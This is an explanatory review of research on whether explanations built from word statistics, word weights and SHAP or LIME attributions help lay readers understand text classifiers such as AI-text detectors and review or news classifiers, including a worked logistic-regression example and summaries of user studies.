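# Do Explanations Based on Word Statistics Help Lay People Judge a Text Classifier's Decisions?

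## How a text classifier's decision is explained with word statistics

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several classes. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort comments into "toxic" and "not toxic", or student essays into "AI-written" and "human-written". Classification is much older than computers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives sorting mail and grading homework as everyday examples.

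A text classifier usually returns only a label, perhaps with a probability. People who receive the label often want a reason for it. One way to give a reason is to cite measurable properties of the writing, such as long sentences or an author who hardly ever writes "I". Such reasons look easy to understand because anyone can count words. Whether they help lay users (people without training in machine learning, however well educated otherwise) depends partly on where the numbers come from and how the program uses them to reach a decision.

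### Turning a text into numbers

The developers of a text classifier first choose its features, which are the measurable properties it uses as input. A feature computed over a whole text is a document statistic. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) separated AI-generated from human writing using only 14 document statistics. These include mean sentence length, the share of words longer than six letters, and lexical diversity, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

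The definitions are simple, but readers would not always guess them. The software that Shan and colleagues used measures sentence length in tokens and counts each punctuation mark as one, so a writer who counts only words will get a smaller number.

Another common document statistic is the word category count, which is how often a text uses words from a fixed list, usually given as a percentage. The best-known program for producing these counts is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). Its current version has more than 100 built-in lists, called dictionaries. The "affiliation" dictionary has over 350 entries, including "community" and "together", and the "cognitive processes" dictionary has over 1,000. For each dictionary, LIWC counts the matching words in the text and divides by the total number of words. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech contains 50 positive-emotion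 words, so it scores 5.0% for positive emotion. A word can count in several categories. For example, "celebrate" is in both the positive emotion and achievement dictionaries.

Matching takes no account of context. "Mad" counts as an anger word even in "he's mad for her". LIWC's makers admit this openly and argue that such errors seldom matter in longer texts, where one misread word is a small part of the total. They advise some scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words, which would cover a good many online comments. (Whether a label like "affiliation" describes what its list counts is a separate problem.)

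In *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) note that LIWC also reports words per sentence, "big words" of seven letters or more, and a few summary scores, such as "Authentic", whose exact formulas are not public. They also found that researchers have used LIWC's output as classifier features, for instance to predict which posts would disappear from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. An explanation of such a classifier's decision would have to refer to these statistics, because they are the classifier's input.

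### The arithmetic of one decision

Logistic regression is the easiest kind of classifier to follow by hand, and it is the kind that Shan and colleagues trained. It adds up the evidence from all the features into a score *s* and then converts the score into a probability *p*:

s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here *z* is a feature's standardised value, which is the text's value minus the average over the training texts, divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely those texts vary. A value of 0 means the text is average on that feature, and +1 means it is one SD above average. The weight *w* sets how strongly the feature counts and in which direction. The computer learns the weights from texts whose class is already known. The intercept *b* is the score of a text that is average on every feature. A feature's contribution to a decision is its weight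 times its standardised value.

The following example is invented. A student hands in an essay, and a three-feature classifier flags it as AI-written.

| Feature | This essay | Average | SD | Standardised value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence length | 26 words | 20 words | 4 | +1.5 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| First-person words | 1 per 100 | 3 per 100 | 2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
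| Long words | 18% | 20% | 5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The three contributions add up to 1.6. Adding the intercept of −0.6 gives a score of 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that the essay is AI-written. The classifier flags any essay with a probability above 0.5, so it flags this one.

The directions of the first two weights match known tendencies of AI text. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, lists longer sentences and fewer first-person pronouns among these tendencies. In the first-person row, the weight is negative and the essay's value is below average, so their product is positive and the shortage of "I" and "my" counts as evidence for AI.

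If the student had written 20-word sentences and changed nothing else, the first contribution would drop to zero, the score would fall to −0.2 and the probability to about 0.45, and the essay would pass. The tipping point is 21 words per sentence, where the score is exactly zero. With the long sentences left as they are, the essay would also pass if it had a little over four first-person words per 100 instead of one. In a 500-word essay, that means 22 instead of 5.

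Contributions add up in the score but not in the probability. Here the +1.2 from sentence length raises the probability by 28 percentage points. In an essay with a total score of 4, losing the same 1.2 would lower the probability only from 0.98 to 0.94. Readers misunderstand "+1.2" if they take it for a percentage or for a fixed share of responsibility for the decision.

### What "your sentences average 26 words" leaves out

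To spare the student the full table, a designer might show only one line, "Your sentences average 26 words." This line is true and names the feature with the largest contribution, but it omits nearly all of the table.

The student cannot tell from this figure alone whether 26 words per sentence is a lot. The student would also need the average for human essays, which is 20, and the standard deviation, because six words above average would be unremarkable if human essays commonly varied by ten. The student also cannot tell whether long sentences count for or against human authorship. Many people would guess that they suggest a practised human writer.

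The explanation also leaves out the other features, which can reverse the outcome. A second essay with the same average sentence length and share of long words, but with six first-person words per 100, has a score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38, so it passes. "Your sentences average 26 words" is true of both essays, so it cannot be the whole reason the first was flagged, though a student could easily think it is.

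An average also doesn't show where in the text the evidence lies. Eight sentences of 20 words and two of 50 average 26 words per sentence. A student given that average would look through the essay and find mostly sentences of ordinary length.

A reader can safely imagine changing one of three unrelated features while the others stay fixed, but real sets of features overlap, which makes the explanation harder to act on. The 14 features that Shan and colleagues used include the Gunning Fog index, a readability formula with two parts, one of which is 0.4 times the average sentence length. Cutting the average sentence by six words therefore lowers the index by 2.4, and the index has its own weight. Shorter sentences would change the score through more than one feature, but the contribution shown for sentence length covers only one of them.

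The last omission is the most serious for an accused person. A large contribution from sentence length means that this feature raised the classifier's score, but it does not show that long sentences are a sign of machine authorship in general, let alone in this case. Shan and colleagues describe their results as associational rather than causal.

### One decision and the whole model

The table above is what researchers call a local explanation, because it explains one decision about one essay. A global explanation describes which features matter to the model across all the texts it handles. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions (2022)* describes local attribution as an extremely popular approach, in which each feature gets one number for a single prediction. It also mentions alternatives such as showing similar examples.

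The two kinds of explanation can differ without either being wrong. Shan and colleagues measured global importance by shuffling one feature's values in the training data, retraining the classifier and recording how much accuracy fell. Lexical diversity and entropy (a measure of how evenly a text spreads its use of different words) mattered most consistently. Mean sentence length hardly mattered, as shuffling it lowered accuracy by at most about four percentage points, and usually by one or none, across the separate classifiers for five kinds of writing and eight AI models. But it could still contribute more than any other feature to the decision on an essay with extraordinarily long sentences. A student who reads "sentence length is unimportant to this detector" and then finds it at the top of the list for the flagged essay may well suspect a fault.

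The weight of a weak feature can even change sign when a classifier is retrained on different texts. When Shan and colleagues retrained their detector, leaving out one AI model or one kind of writing at a time, ten of the 14 weights kept the same sign throughout. The other four were mostly of low importance and included several readability and sentence-level measures. So the plus sign beside sentence length in the invented example applies only to that classifier, and a detector trained on other texts could treat long sentences as a sign of human writing.

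### Explanations made of single words

In research with lay readers, text classifiers are explained far more often with word weights than with document statistics. Word-weight explanations highlight or list single words with a score for each word's influence on the decision. Both types are feature-based explanations, since they name input features and their influence. Readers can see a highlighted word in the text and judge at once whether it relates to the topic. Average sentence length, however, is a property of the whole text that readers cannot see directly, and it means little without other texts to compare it with. Findings about highlighted words therefore cannot be applied to document statistics without further argument.

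The best-known method for producing word weights is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original, and reports the words with the largest weights, up to a fixed number. Because it treats the classifier as a black box, it works for any classifier, including those whose real features no reader could interpret. However, its explanations can contain only the presence or absence of words. Ribeiro and colleagues note the same limit for images, since no list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned images "retro". Similarly, if a text classifier relied on sentence length, LIME would have to spread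 the effect over individual words, and the reader would see highlighted words with no obvious theme.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which works with any kind of feature, including document statistics. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the text, then adds the text's features one at a time and measures how much each changes the expected output. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages over all possible orders (six, for three features). The contributions always add up to the difference between the average output and the actual one. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing the credit has this property together with two further reasonable ones. For a linear model with unrelated features,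 each contribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so the contributions in the table are SHAP values. In the invented essay, the weight of 0.8 per standard deviation equals 0.2 per word, so six extra words contribute +1.2.

Ribeiro and colleagues also show what a word-weight explanation can reveal. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the texts held back for testing. The explanation for one message showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Any reader can see that something is wrong, because "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but few can judge as easily whether 26 words per sentence has anything to do with AI.

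### A current system: NOTAI.AI

NOTAI.AI is a public website that detects AI-generated text and explains its decisions with document statistics. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 22 features. Fifteen are style and readability statistics, such as average sentence length, the share of commas and the share of words that occur only once. Six measure how predictable each sentence is to a language model, and the last is the score of a separate neural detector. The classifier is a large collection of decision trees, and a version of SHAP made for trees computes how much each feature contributed to the decision. A user who pastes in a text gets a label, a probability and two ranked lists of features with their raw values. One list shows the features that point towards AI, and the other shows those that point towards a human author. A language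 model can turn the lists into a short explanation in ordinary prose.

The system works well on texts like those it was trained on. On the test set, it wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts, or 5.3%. On average, sentence predictability contributes most, followed by the neural detector's score, and a student could not verify either by rereading the essay. The features that are easiest for a reader to check count for less.

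A single weight cannot describe the effect of sentence length. In the glossary that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues wrote for their language model, averages below about 20 tokens count towards AI, averages of about 20 to 27 count towards a human author, and averages of 29 to 36 count towards AI again. The invented essay's average of 26 would therefore usually count in the student's favour. The glossary includes a warning that these ranges come from one dataset and may not transfer to other texts, and that the contribution computed for the text at hand takes precedence. This advice is right, but it also means that a user cannot learn a rule such as "long sentences look like AI" from one result and apply it to the next essay.

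The website also lets users subtract selected contributions and see an adjusted probability. In the three-feature example, subtracting the +1.2 gives exactly the result for an essay with 20-word sentences. In NOTAI.AI, the adjusted probability is only approximate, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others and the website does not rerun the classifier. The interface displays this caveat beside the adjusted probability.

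Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the classifier's decision. The contributions add up to the classifier's score almost perfectly. For 500 texts, two AI models then compared the prose explanations with the numbers behind them. One model passed 98.6% of the explanations, and the other passed 94.5% of those it managed to judge. The two models rarely failed the same explanations, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution, but the prose does seem to match the numbers most of the time. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues have not tested whether a teacher or a student reads that prose correctly, or judges the essay better for having read it. They acknowledge that their evaluation does not show any improvement in users' judgments, and they leave user studies to future work.

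### Four things "help" can mean

Anyone who ran that user study would have to decide what to measure. Researchers have measured quite different things when testing whether explanations help users.

The most basic is comprehension, which is whether a reader correctly reports what an explanation does and does not show. A reader who understood the table for the flagged essay would answer that having few first-person words raised the essay's score, that its share of long words slightly lowered the score, and that none of this proves who wrote the essay.

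A prediction test requires more of the reader, who gets a new text, perhaps with its statistics, and guesses what the classifier will output. Someone could understand every row of the first table and still fail, because guessing correctly requires combining several features and remembering roughly how much each one counts. A reader can also do well without learning anything from the explanations. If the classifier labels nearly every text "AI-written", always guessing that label will usually be right.

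A teacher who uses an AI detector wants to know when to disregard it. Researchers call it overreliance when a reader accepts a classifier's decision that is wrong. Being able to predict the classifier's decisions does not prevent this. The teacher may foresee that the detector will flag an essay with long sentences and few first-person words, and still not know whether the student used AI. To catch a mistake, the teacher needs other evidence, such as the student's earlier work, or at least a reason to think that the cited features are poor evidence for this type of essay, such as a formal essay for a school that discourages the word "I".

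Finally, the reader may be the person the decision is about. The student knows who wrote the essay, and therefore whether the flag is correct. They have to decide whether to accept the decision or contest it, and on what grounds. The line about 26-word sentences gives them something to respond to, but it may tempt them to defend their sentences when a better defence would be that the detector also flags some human essays. At NOTAI.AI's test rate, that would be about one human essay in nineteen, but lists of feature contributions don't include this figure.

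## What people said when shown word-category explanations

Very few researchers have shown document statistics to lay users and recorded what happened. The closest studies tested three systems: a tool that scores personality from Facebook posts, a program that helps writers disguise their style, and an assistant that rates news articles. Only about 250 people saw statistics in these studies, and nobody tested whether they understood them. The evidence consists of comments, ratings and records of what people did. Comments from a dozen or so people can show where readers get stuck, but not how many do. Readers who like an explanation may also be no better at judging the classifier's decision.

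### Articles and prepositions as signs of personality

The most direct evidence on word category counts comes from PersonalityInsights, a prototype that Xu, Gou and colleagues (2017) describe in *Raising Awareness of Conveyed Personality In Social Media Traces*. It scores a person's own Facebook posts on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each trait score is a weighted sum of LIWC category counts, much like the score in the student essay example, and is converted into a percentile by comparison with the scores of three million social media users. The prototype is not strictly a text classifier, since it assigns no class, but the reader has to make sense of the same kind of arithmetic.

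Users saw a chart of their five trait scores and, for each post, a bar chart of how much it contributed to each score. Clicking a bar opened a table of the words responsible, with words that raised the score in green and words that lowered it in red. The table also gave an explanation based on LIWC categories. For instance, "us", "with" and "along" belong to the "Inclusive" category, which raises the agreeableness score.

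Xu and colleagues recruited 16 participants through the Facebook group of a large technology company in California. These participants may well know more about software than most lay users. Each reviewed half of their old posts with PersonalityInsights and the other half with a control interface, which described the Big Five personality traits and had the same editing buttons but showed no analysis.

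Afterwards, participants said they were more aware that their posts conveyed a personality, and more concerned about it. They credited both changes mainly to PersonalityInsights, so spending an hour thinking about personality probably doesn't explain them. Still, these are self-reports of what influenced them, and participants had just used both interfaces and could easily guess which one the researchers favored.

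Most participants found the word table difficult to understand at first. One called it "a little bit confusing" because most of the listed words seemed to be prepositions and articles with little meaning of their own. Another did not understand the categories and wondered how "a" and "one" could reveal anything about personality, but supposed that there must be some psychological reason behind the categories.

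The model relies on correlations between personality traits and LIWC categories, like those earlier researchers had found in blogs and text messages. But a reader can't recognise a correlation across many writers in a single post. When "with" is highlighted in green, the reader learns only that the program counted the word. The label "Inclusive" suggests friendliness, but the program would count "with" the same way in "I'm done with Mondays".

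Whole posts were easier to interpret. One participant was impressed that the posts ranked lowest for conscientiousness were complaints about having no time for exams. This is a weaker check than it seems, because the participant was judging what the posts were about, while the program had only counted words. The ranking may have been right for reasons that had little to do with exams.

After looking at several posts, some participants began to interpret the word table as well. One decided that a post sounded "very sensitive" because it contained the word "pretty". Xu and colleagues describe this as learning to make sense of the results. That may be right, but without a comprehension question we can't tell whether the participant understood the results or came up with a plausible story about a word that hardly affected the overall score.

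Participants could edit, hide or delete any post, but they made only 1.1 edits each on average. "I don't know how to revise it," one said after seeing the word-level view, and another asked for suggested rewordings. However, the explanation was not the only reason for the inaction.

Some participants wanted to keep their old posts as a record of who they had been, and some worried that editing them would look fake. Others doubted the scores. On average, participants rated how well the computed personality matched their own view of themselves at 3 out of 5.

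### Writers who had to change their statistics

*Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"* (McDonald, Afroz and colleagues, 2012) presents Anonymouth, a program that helps people hide from authorship classifiers, which are text classifiers whose classes are possible authors. The program gave its users a much better reason to act. The ten people who tried it all had a college degree or were working on one, and none knew anything about linguistics or stylometry, the statistical study of writing style.

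Each participant supplied about 6,500 words of earlier writing and a document of about 500 words to disguise. The classifier had to choose the document's author from among the participant and six other people. Participants then edited the document for up to an hour, trying to lower the probability the classifier gave them to below one in seven, the chance level.

The classifier used nine features, including average sentence length, the number of sentences and the Gunning Fog index. For each one, Anonymouth charted the document's current value, the normal range for the participant's own writing, and a target based on other people's documents. Participants could see whether a value was typical of them and which way to move it, which a statement like "Your sentences average 26 words" doesn't show. Anonymouth also gave written suggestions, such as replacing short words that occurred only once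 with longer words already in the text.

Eight of the ten writers lowered the probability that the classifier gave their own name, and six got it below one in seven. Of the two who did not lower it, one made no changes, and the classifier had failed to recognise the other's document even before editing. Seven of the eight who lowered it ended up with fewer, longer sentences.

People without training can therefore act on document statistics, at least when there are only nine, each has a target, and the program scores the text again after they edit it. It is less clear whether they understood the statistics, because a person can lengthen sentences when told to without knowing how sentence length relates to authorship.

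The first two participants could not follow suggestions based on a second set of about 700 features, most of which were very low-level, such as how often particular pairs and triples of letters occur. McDonald and colleagues dropped this set from the user study. The advice itself was sound, because when the researchers changed the feature values directly, without rewriting any text, they hid nine of the ten documents by changing 96 of 696 values. A program can change one value without affecting the others, but a person has to find new words, which change other counts too.

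*Anonymouth Revamped* (2013), which describes the program's next version, says that telling users to increase or decrease raw features, such as letter sequences, had made the old version "completely unusable". That was the developers' own judgment, and it applies more clearly to letter sequences than to sentence length, which most of the ten participants managed to change. The new version offers other ways to express an idea, which is close to what the PersonalityInsights participant had asked for.

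### News readers who saw four features

The participants in both studies were looking at their own writing, so they knew what they had meant and who had written it. People who judge someone else's text have less information. In *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles*, by far the largest of the three studies, Horne, Nevo and colleagues (2019) asked 654 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate political news articles for reliability and bias on scales from 1 to 10. The typical participant had a four-year college degree.

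Horne and colleagues established the right answers by having four members of their team and an outside communications expert rate the articles separately, then keeping only those on which all five agreed. They also ran two text classifiers on these articles, one for reliability and one for bias. Both classifiers were large collections of decision trees that used features such as word usage, emotional tone, subjectivity and sentence complexity.

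About a third of the participants read the articles without help. Another third also saw a line in bold red type giving the chance, according to "our smart AI system", that the article was reliable or biased. The rest saw this score plus the four most important features, which were document statistics such as "text subjectivity", with four to eight highlighted examples in the article.

| Type of article | Direction of a better rating | No AI | Score only | Score and features |
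|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Higher reliability | 6.64 | 7.34 | 7.10 |
| Unreliable | Lower reliability | 5.01 | 4.79 | 3.84 |
| Biased | Higher bias | 6.58 | 6.97 | 7.15 |
| Unbiased | Lower bias | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

The explanation made the most difference for unreliable articles. Participants who saw the features rated these articles more than a point lower than participants without AI did, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The score alone had no significant effect on ratings of these articles.

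Horne and colleagues conclude that an AI assistant needs explanations to be effective, but their figures support this only for unreliable articles. For reliable articles, the score alone worked at least as well as the score with explanations. For biased ones, participants with the features did better than participants without AI, but not significantly better than those with the score alone. For unbiased ones, the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Horne and colleagues suggest that the program can highlight subjective or emotional language but has little to highlight when such language is absent. The same problem would arise with the student essay, where part of the evidence was a shortage of "I" and "my".

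My main doubt about these results concerns the articles.

The classifiers were right about every text, so a participant who moved towards the AI's verdict without understanding anything would have given better ratings throughout. Better ratings therefore don't show better judgement. The study also could not detect overreliance, because the classifiers made no wrong decisions for participants to accept.

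Some participants deferred to the AI. One wrote, "I based it on the AI system since I know nothing about this," and another went along with the AI because it gave a 95% chance. None of the published comments that credit the AI names a feature. Other comments mention style, such as opinion statements, grammatical errors and an aggressive tone. But Horne and colleagues don't say which group these came from, and people can notice an aggressive tone without any AI.

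Even so, the score alone did not lower people's ratings of unreliable articles, while the fuller version did, so something in the explanation had an effect. It may have been the feature names, but it may equally have been the highlighting, which would draw attention to loaded language whatever the label, or just the appearance of a more thorough analysis. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to show the feature names and the highlighting separately, to different groups.

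Participants may also have misread the feature lists. One classifier's list included "text subjectivity" and the other's included "text objectivity". These are the same measurement with the scale reversed, and an automatic selection procedure happened to pick a different one for each classifier. A reader could reasonably assume that the system had checked two separate things.

Another problem is that Horne and colleagues ranked the features by how much each one helps the decision trees separate the classes, averaged over all the trees. This measure normally gives a global explanation. If it did here, the four features on the screen may not have been the four that most affected the classifier's decision about the article a participant was reading.

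Ratings also varied with participants' habits and knowledge. People who often shared news on social media were the most easily taken in by unreliable articles, rating them 6.25 without AI and 4.25 if they saw the explanation. People who never shared news rated them 4.5 and 3.75. People very familiar with US politics rated reliable articles 6.6 without AI and 7.7 with the score, while people with no such familiarity rated them 6.3 and 6.6. Horne and colleagues say this gap grows with AI assistance, but their test for such an interaction was not significant. They did not compare participants by education.

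### Highlighted words without a stated reason

More recently, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of fake-review detection in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, though these explanations used word weights, not document statistics. They began by asking ten people how they spot a fake product review. All ten had university degrees, and several worked or studied in computing.

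The interviewees mostly relied on properties of the whole review. They thought a review seemed genuine if it was short and plain or mentioned both good and bad points. Contradictions, repeated urging to buy, and great length made them suspicious. Length is a document statistic, so people are evidently willing to reason from one, but the interviewees also had an interpretation of it. They thought a long review sounded more like a product description than a customer's experience. This interpretation could be wrong, and one interviewee stopped believing that fakes are long and polished after seeing how the system had classified some reviews.

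Naveed and colleagues then showed six reviews to 166 online participants, nearly all of whom reported moderate or high familiarity with AI. Each review came with two explanations side by side. One was the review with the influential words coloured in. The other was a short list of reasons in everyday language, which ChatGPT wrote following instructions based on the interviews. One of these reasons, which a reader can check in seconds, was that the reviewer had bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son.

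Participants strongly preferred the written reasons to highlighting. They compared the two on six qualities, using a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), and the averages ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. The differences between qualities mean little, because most of the ratings were correlated. Satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, which suggests participants were largely expressing one general preference.

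The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. One participant could not tell what the highlighting meant or what connected the highlighted words. Another wanted a short note beside the words on why they were relevant. Fake and genuine reviews also share much of their vocabulary, so a highlighted "great" could appear in either. Even a word with an obvious meaning can predict an unexpected label, as the title of *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) indicates. A few participants liked the highlighting because it was quick to scan. Some found the written reasons too long or repetitive, and several proposed combining highlighting with written reasons.

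These results do not show that the written reasons gave people a more accurate picture of the classifier. The written reasons came with ChatGPT's own classifications, while the highlighting came from a different classifier. Naveed and colleagues had instructed ChatGPT to give reasons that people find natural, and they did not assess whether those reasons were faithful. ChatGPT also classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a fluent explanation of a wrong answer.

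The complaint about missing reasons probably applies to document statistics too. A reader who sees only "average sentence length: 26 words" can't tell why it matters, just as a reader who sees the word "great" coloured can't. A designer could add a sentence giving the reason. But for many statistics, the only accurate reason would be that the two classes of training texts happened to differ in that respect, which seems unlikely to satisfy the participant who asked how "a" and "one" could reveal a personality.

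## Experiments on whether readers interpret the explanations correctly

To find out whether people understood an explanation, researchers have to ask them questions about it and check the answers against it. Nobody seems to have done this with document statistics, so the evidence comes mainly from two experiments with word weights and one with a program that predicts health risks.

### How important was this word?

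*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read highlighted text as intended, with a darker colour meaning that the word mattered more. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews. Every word had a background between white and deep red, supposedly showing how much it had influenced a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the program, on a scale from 1 to 7.

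Schuff and colleagues had in fact coloured the words at random, differently for each participant, without any program judging the sentences. With random colours, long words are no darker on average than short ones, so if people still rate long words as more important, the colours can't be the reason. Nobody can say whether a medium pink deserves a 4 or a 5, so the experiment can only show whether people give the same pink the same rating on every word.

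Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so participants were evidently trying to do what the task required, but word length also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attributed the rise to area, because a longer word has a bigger coloured box behind it. They could not fully explain the fall.

Participants also rated the same colour lower in longer sentences. Longer sentences tend to contain a wider range of shades, and participants seem to have judged each word against the words around it instead of against a fixed scale. One participant counted four levels of highlighting in "Absolutely amazing job!" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it looked like the third darkest.

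Ratings also rose gradually as people saw more sentences, and were still rising at the 150th. Schuff and colleagues think people rate cautiously at first to leave room for more extreme cases later. If so, someone who looks at five explanations reads the colours a little differently from someone who looks at a hundred.

For anyone checking a classifier, the most important distortion came from participants' own opinions. They gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, as if they had been asked which words they themselves would use to judge the review. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". But a classifier that relies on full stops may well be faulty, and explanations are supposed to reveal such faults. A reader who gives the full stop a low rating because it makes no sense misses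 a sign that the classifier may be wrong.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking program, and again found effects of word length, sentence length and repeated exposure. Their third study used 60 new participants and real word weights from a sentiment classifier. Word length still had an effect, but sentence length and repeated exposure had no significant effect. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used sentences from Wikipedia and analysed ratings from 100 workers, 64 of whom saw random scores and 36 of whom saw SHAP values. Word length and repeated exposure affected the ratings in both groups, but sentence length had no effect in the group that saw random scores. Word length is therefore the best established of the three distortions, and sentence length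 is the least certain.

Jacovi and colleagues also found that the colour of one word changes how people rate the word beside it. With random scores, when "York" was moderately dark and "New" was darker, participants tended to rate "York" as more important than its own colour warranted. When the two words were unrelated, a dark word instead made the next one seem less important. The details changed when the scores were SHAP values, so it is safest to conclude only that a neighbouring word's colour affects ratings.

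The size of these distortions is harder to judge, because the published results are mostly curves on an abstract scale. For capital letters in the German study, the spacing of the rating steps in the statistical model allows a rough conversion to rating points. By this estimate, readers rated a word written entirely in capitals about one point higher on the seven-point scale than a lower-case word of the same colour, with a wide margin of error. A capital first letter added about a quarter of a point. Errors of this size would rarely make a reader mistake a pale word for a dark one, but they could easily change how a reader ranks two words with similar weights.

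### Two attempts to correct the ratings

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study, in which each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary highlighting, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bar charts.

To produce the corrected colours, they used the first experiment's ratings to predict how far people would overrate or underrate each word, compared with the same colour in a neutral setting. The program then lightened the words that people would overrate and darkened the others. It had to repeat this many times for each sentence, because changing one word's colour changes how dark the rest look by comparison. In three sample sentences, this removed between 84% and 100% of the predicted distortion.

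The correction worked less well with real readers. With corrected colours, their ratings no longer drifted as the experiment went on, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success. But the drift with ordinary highlighting was not statistically significant in this study, so there may have been little drift to remove. Word length distorted the ratings as much as before, but in a different pattern.

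The simpler bar charts removed the effect of word length. Every word had a bar of the same width, so a long word no longer had more colour than a short one. The scale also had a fixed top and bottom, which Schuff and colleagues had expected to stop readers from judging a word by its rank in the sentence. That tendency remained, as did most of the other distortions.

A list of document statistics with a bar for each feature would avoid the word-length problem in the same way. The other habits seem likely to affect how people read such a list too, though nobody has checked. People who compare each item with its neighbours would probably treat the top feature as important even if all the contributions were tiny. People who give a full stop a lower rating because it makes no sense to them might also underrate the share of commas.

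### Words that seem to point the wrong way

Readers can know how much a word counted without knowing why. The reason is obvious for "terrible" in a negative review, but many influential words look like mistakes. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang trained logistic regression classifiers to separate one-star from five-star Amazon reviews in five product categories, using single words as features. The classifiers worked well, but some of their most influential words pointed in a surprising direction. "Problems" counted towards a positive review and, for car products, "fit" towards a negative one.

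"Problems" is good evidence of a positive review because satisfied customers often write "no more problems" or "without any problems", and the classifier uses only which words a review contains, not how they combine. "Fit" is good evidence of a negative review because buyers expect a car part to fit and seldom mention it unless it doesn't. What "minutes" indicates depends on the product category. It points to a positive review of a car product, where it usually describes a quick installation, and to a negative review of a pet product, where it describes how soon the product broke.

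For their main test, Qu and colleagues chose only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse. To find which of these words would puzzle people, they had a language model guess the sentiment each one conveys. On a separate set of 600 words, the model's guesses had a correlation of 0.91 with those of human participants, so a designer could use the same method to find which parts of an explanation need further explaining.

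The 300 participants were online workers from the United States, Britain and Canada. Each saw four puzzling words. For each word, they first used a slider with no neutral position to say whether it suggested a positive or a negative review. Then they listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word to express that sentiment. Finally, they said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence.

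A sixth of the participants had no help. They chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, no better than chance. They both chose the right sentiment and said that the system should use the word in only 25% of cases. The other 75% includes cases where they accepted the word as evidence for the wrong sentiment, so they did not reject the word in all of them. When they chose the right sentiment, they accepted the word about half the time.

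The other five groups each had a different kind of help. One saw a pie chart of the label distribution, the share of positive and negative reviews among the training reviews containing the word. Another could read 25 positive and 25 negative examples. A third saw patterns, up to five common phrases containing the word for each sentiment, with a few sample reviews. The fourth had the pie chart and the examples, and the fifth had the pie chart and the patterns. The table shows where each group did significantly better than the group without help.

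| Help | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted the word | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Examples | No clear difference | Better | Better |
| Patterns | Better | Narrowly missed significance | Better |
| Examples and distribution | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Patterns and distribution | Better | Better | Better |

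Only patterns combined with the distribution improved all three measures. The distribution was the quickest to use, but it nearly reveals the answer to the first question. If most of the reviews containing "problems" are positive, a participant can choose "positive" without knowing why. Participants who had only this pie chart listed no more valid situations than those without help, and they found the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a feature superficially. The examples always included as many positive reviews as negative ones, so participants could learn from them how people use the word but not which use is more common.

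The third measure is a weaker test of understanding than it seems. A situation counted as valid if it matched the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if that choice was wrong. Someone who wrongly thought "problems" indicates a bad review could list "I had problems with the battery" and get full credit. But some of the answers show insight. One participant reasoned that people don't tend to be happy if something "just works", which is close to the researchers' account of "fit".

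A more serious limitation is that every word in the test was one the system was right to use. The correct answer to the last question was always yes, so anything that made participants more agreeable would have raised their scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same help would let people reject a bad feature. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier used the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism. A pie chart for that word would have shown 99% atheism, which would have been very persuasive. Sample messages would have revealed the problem, because the word often appeared in their headers.

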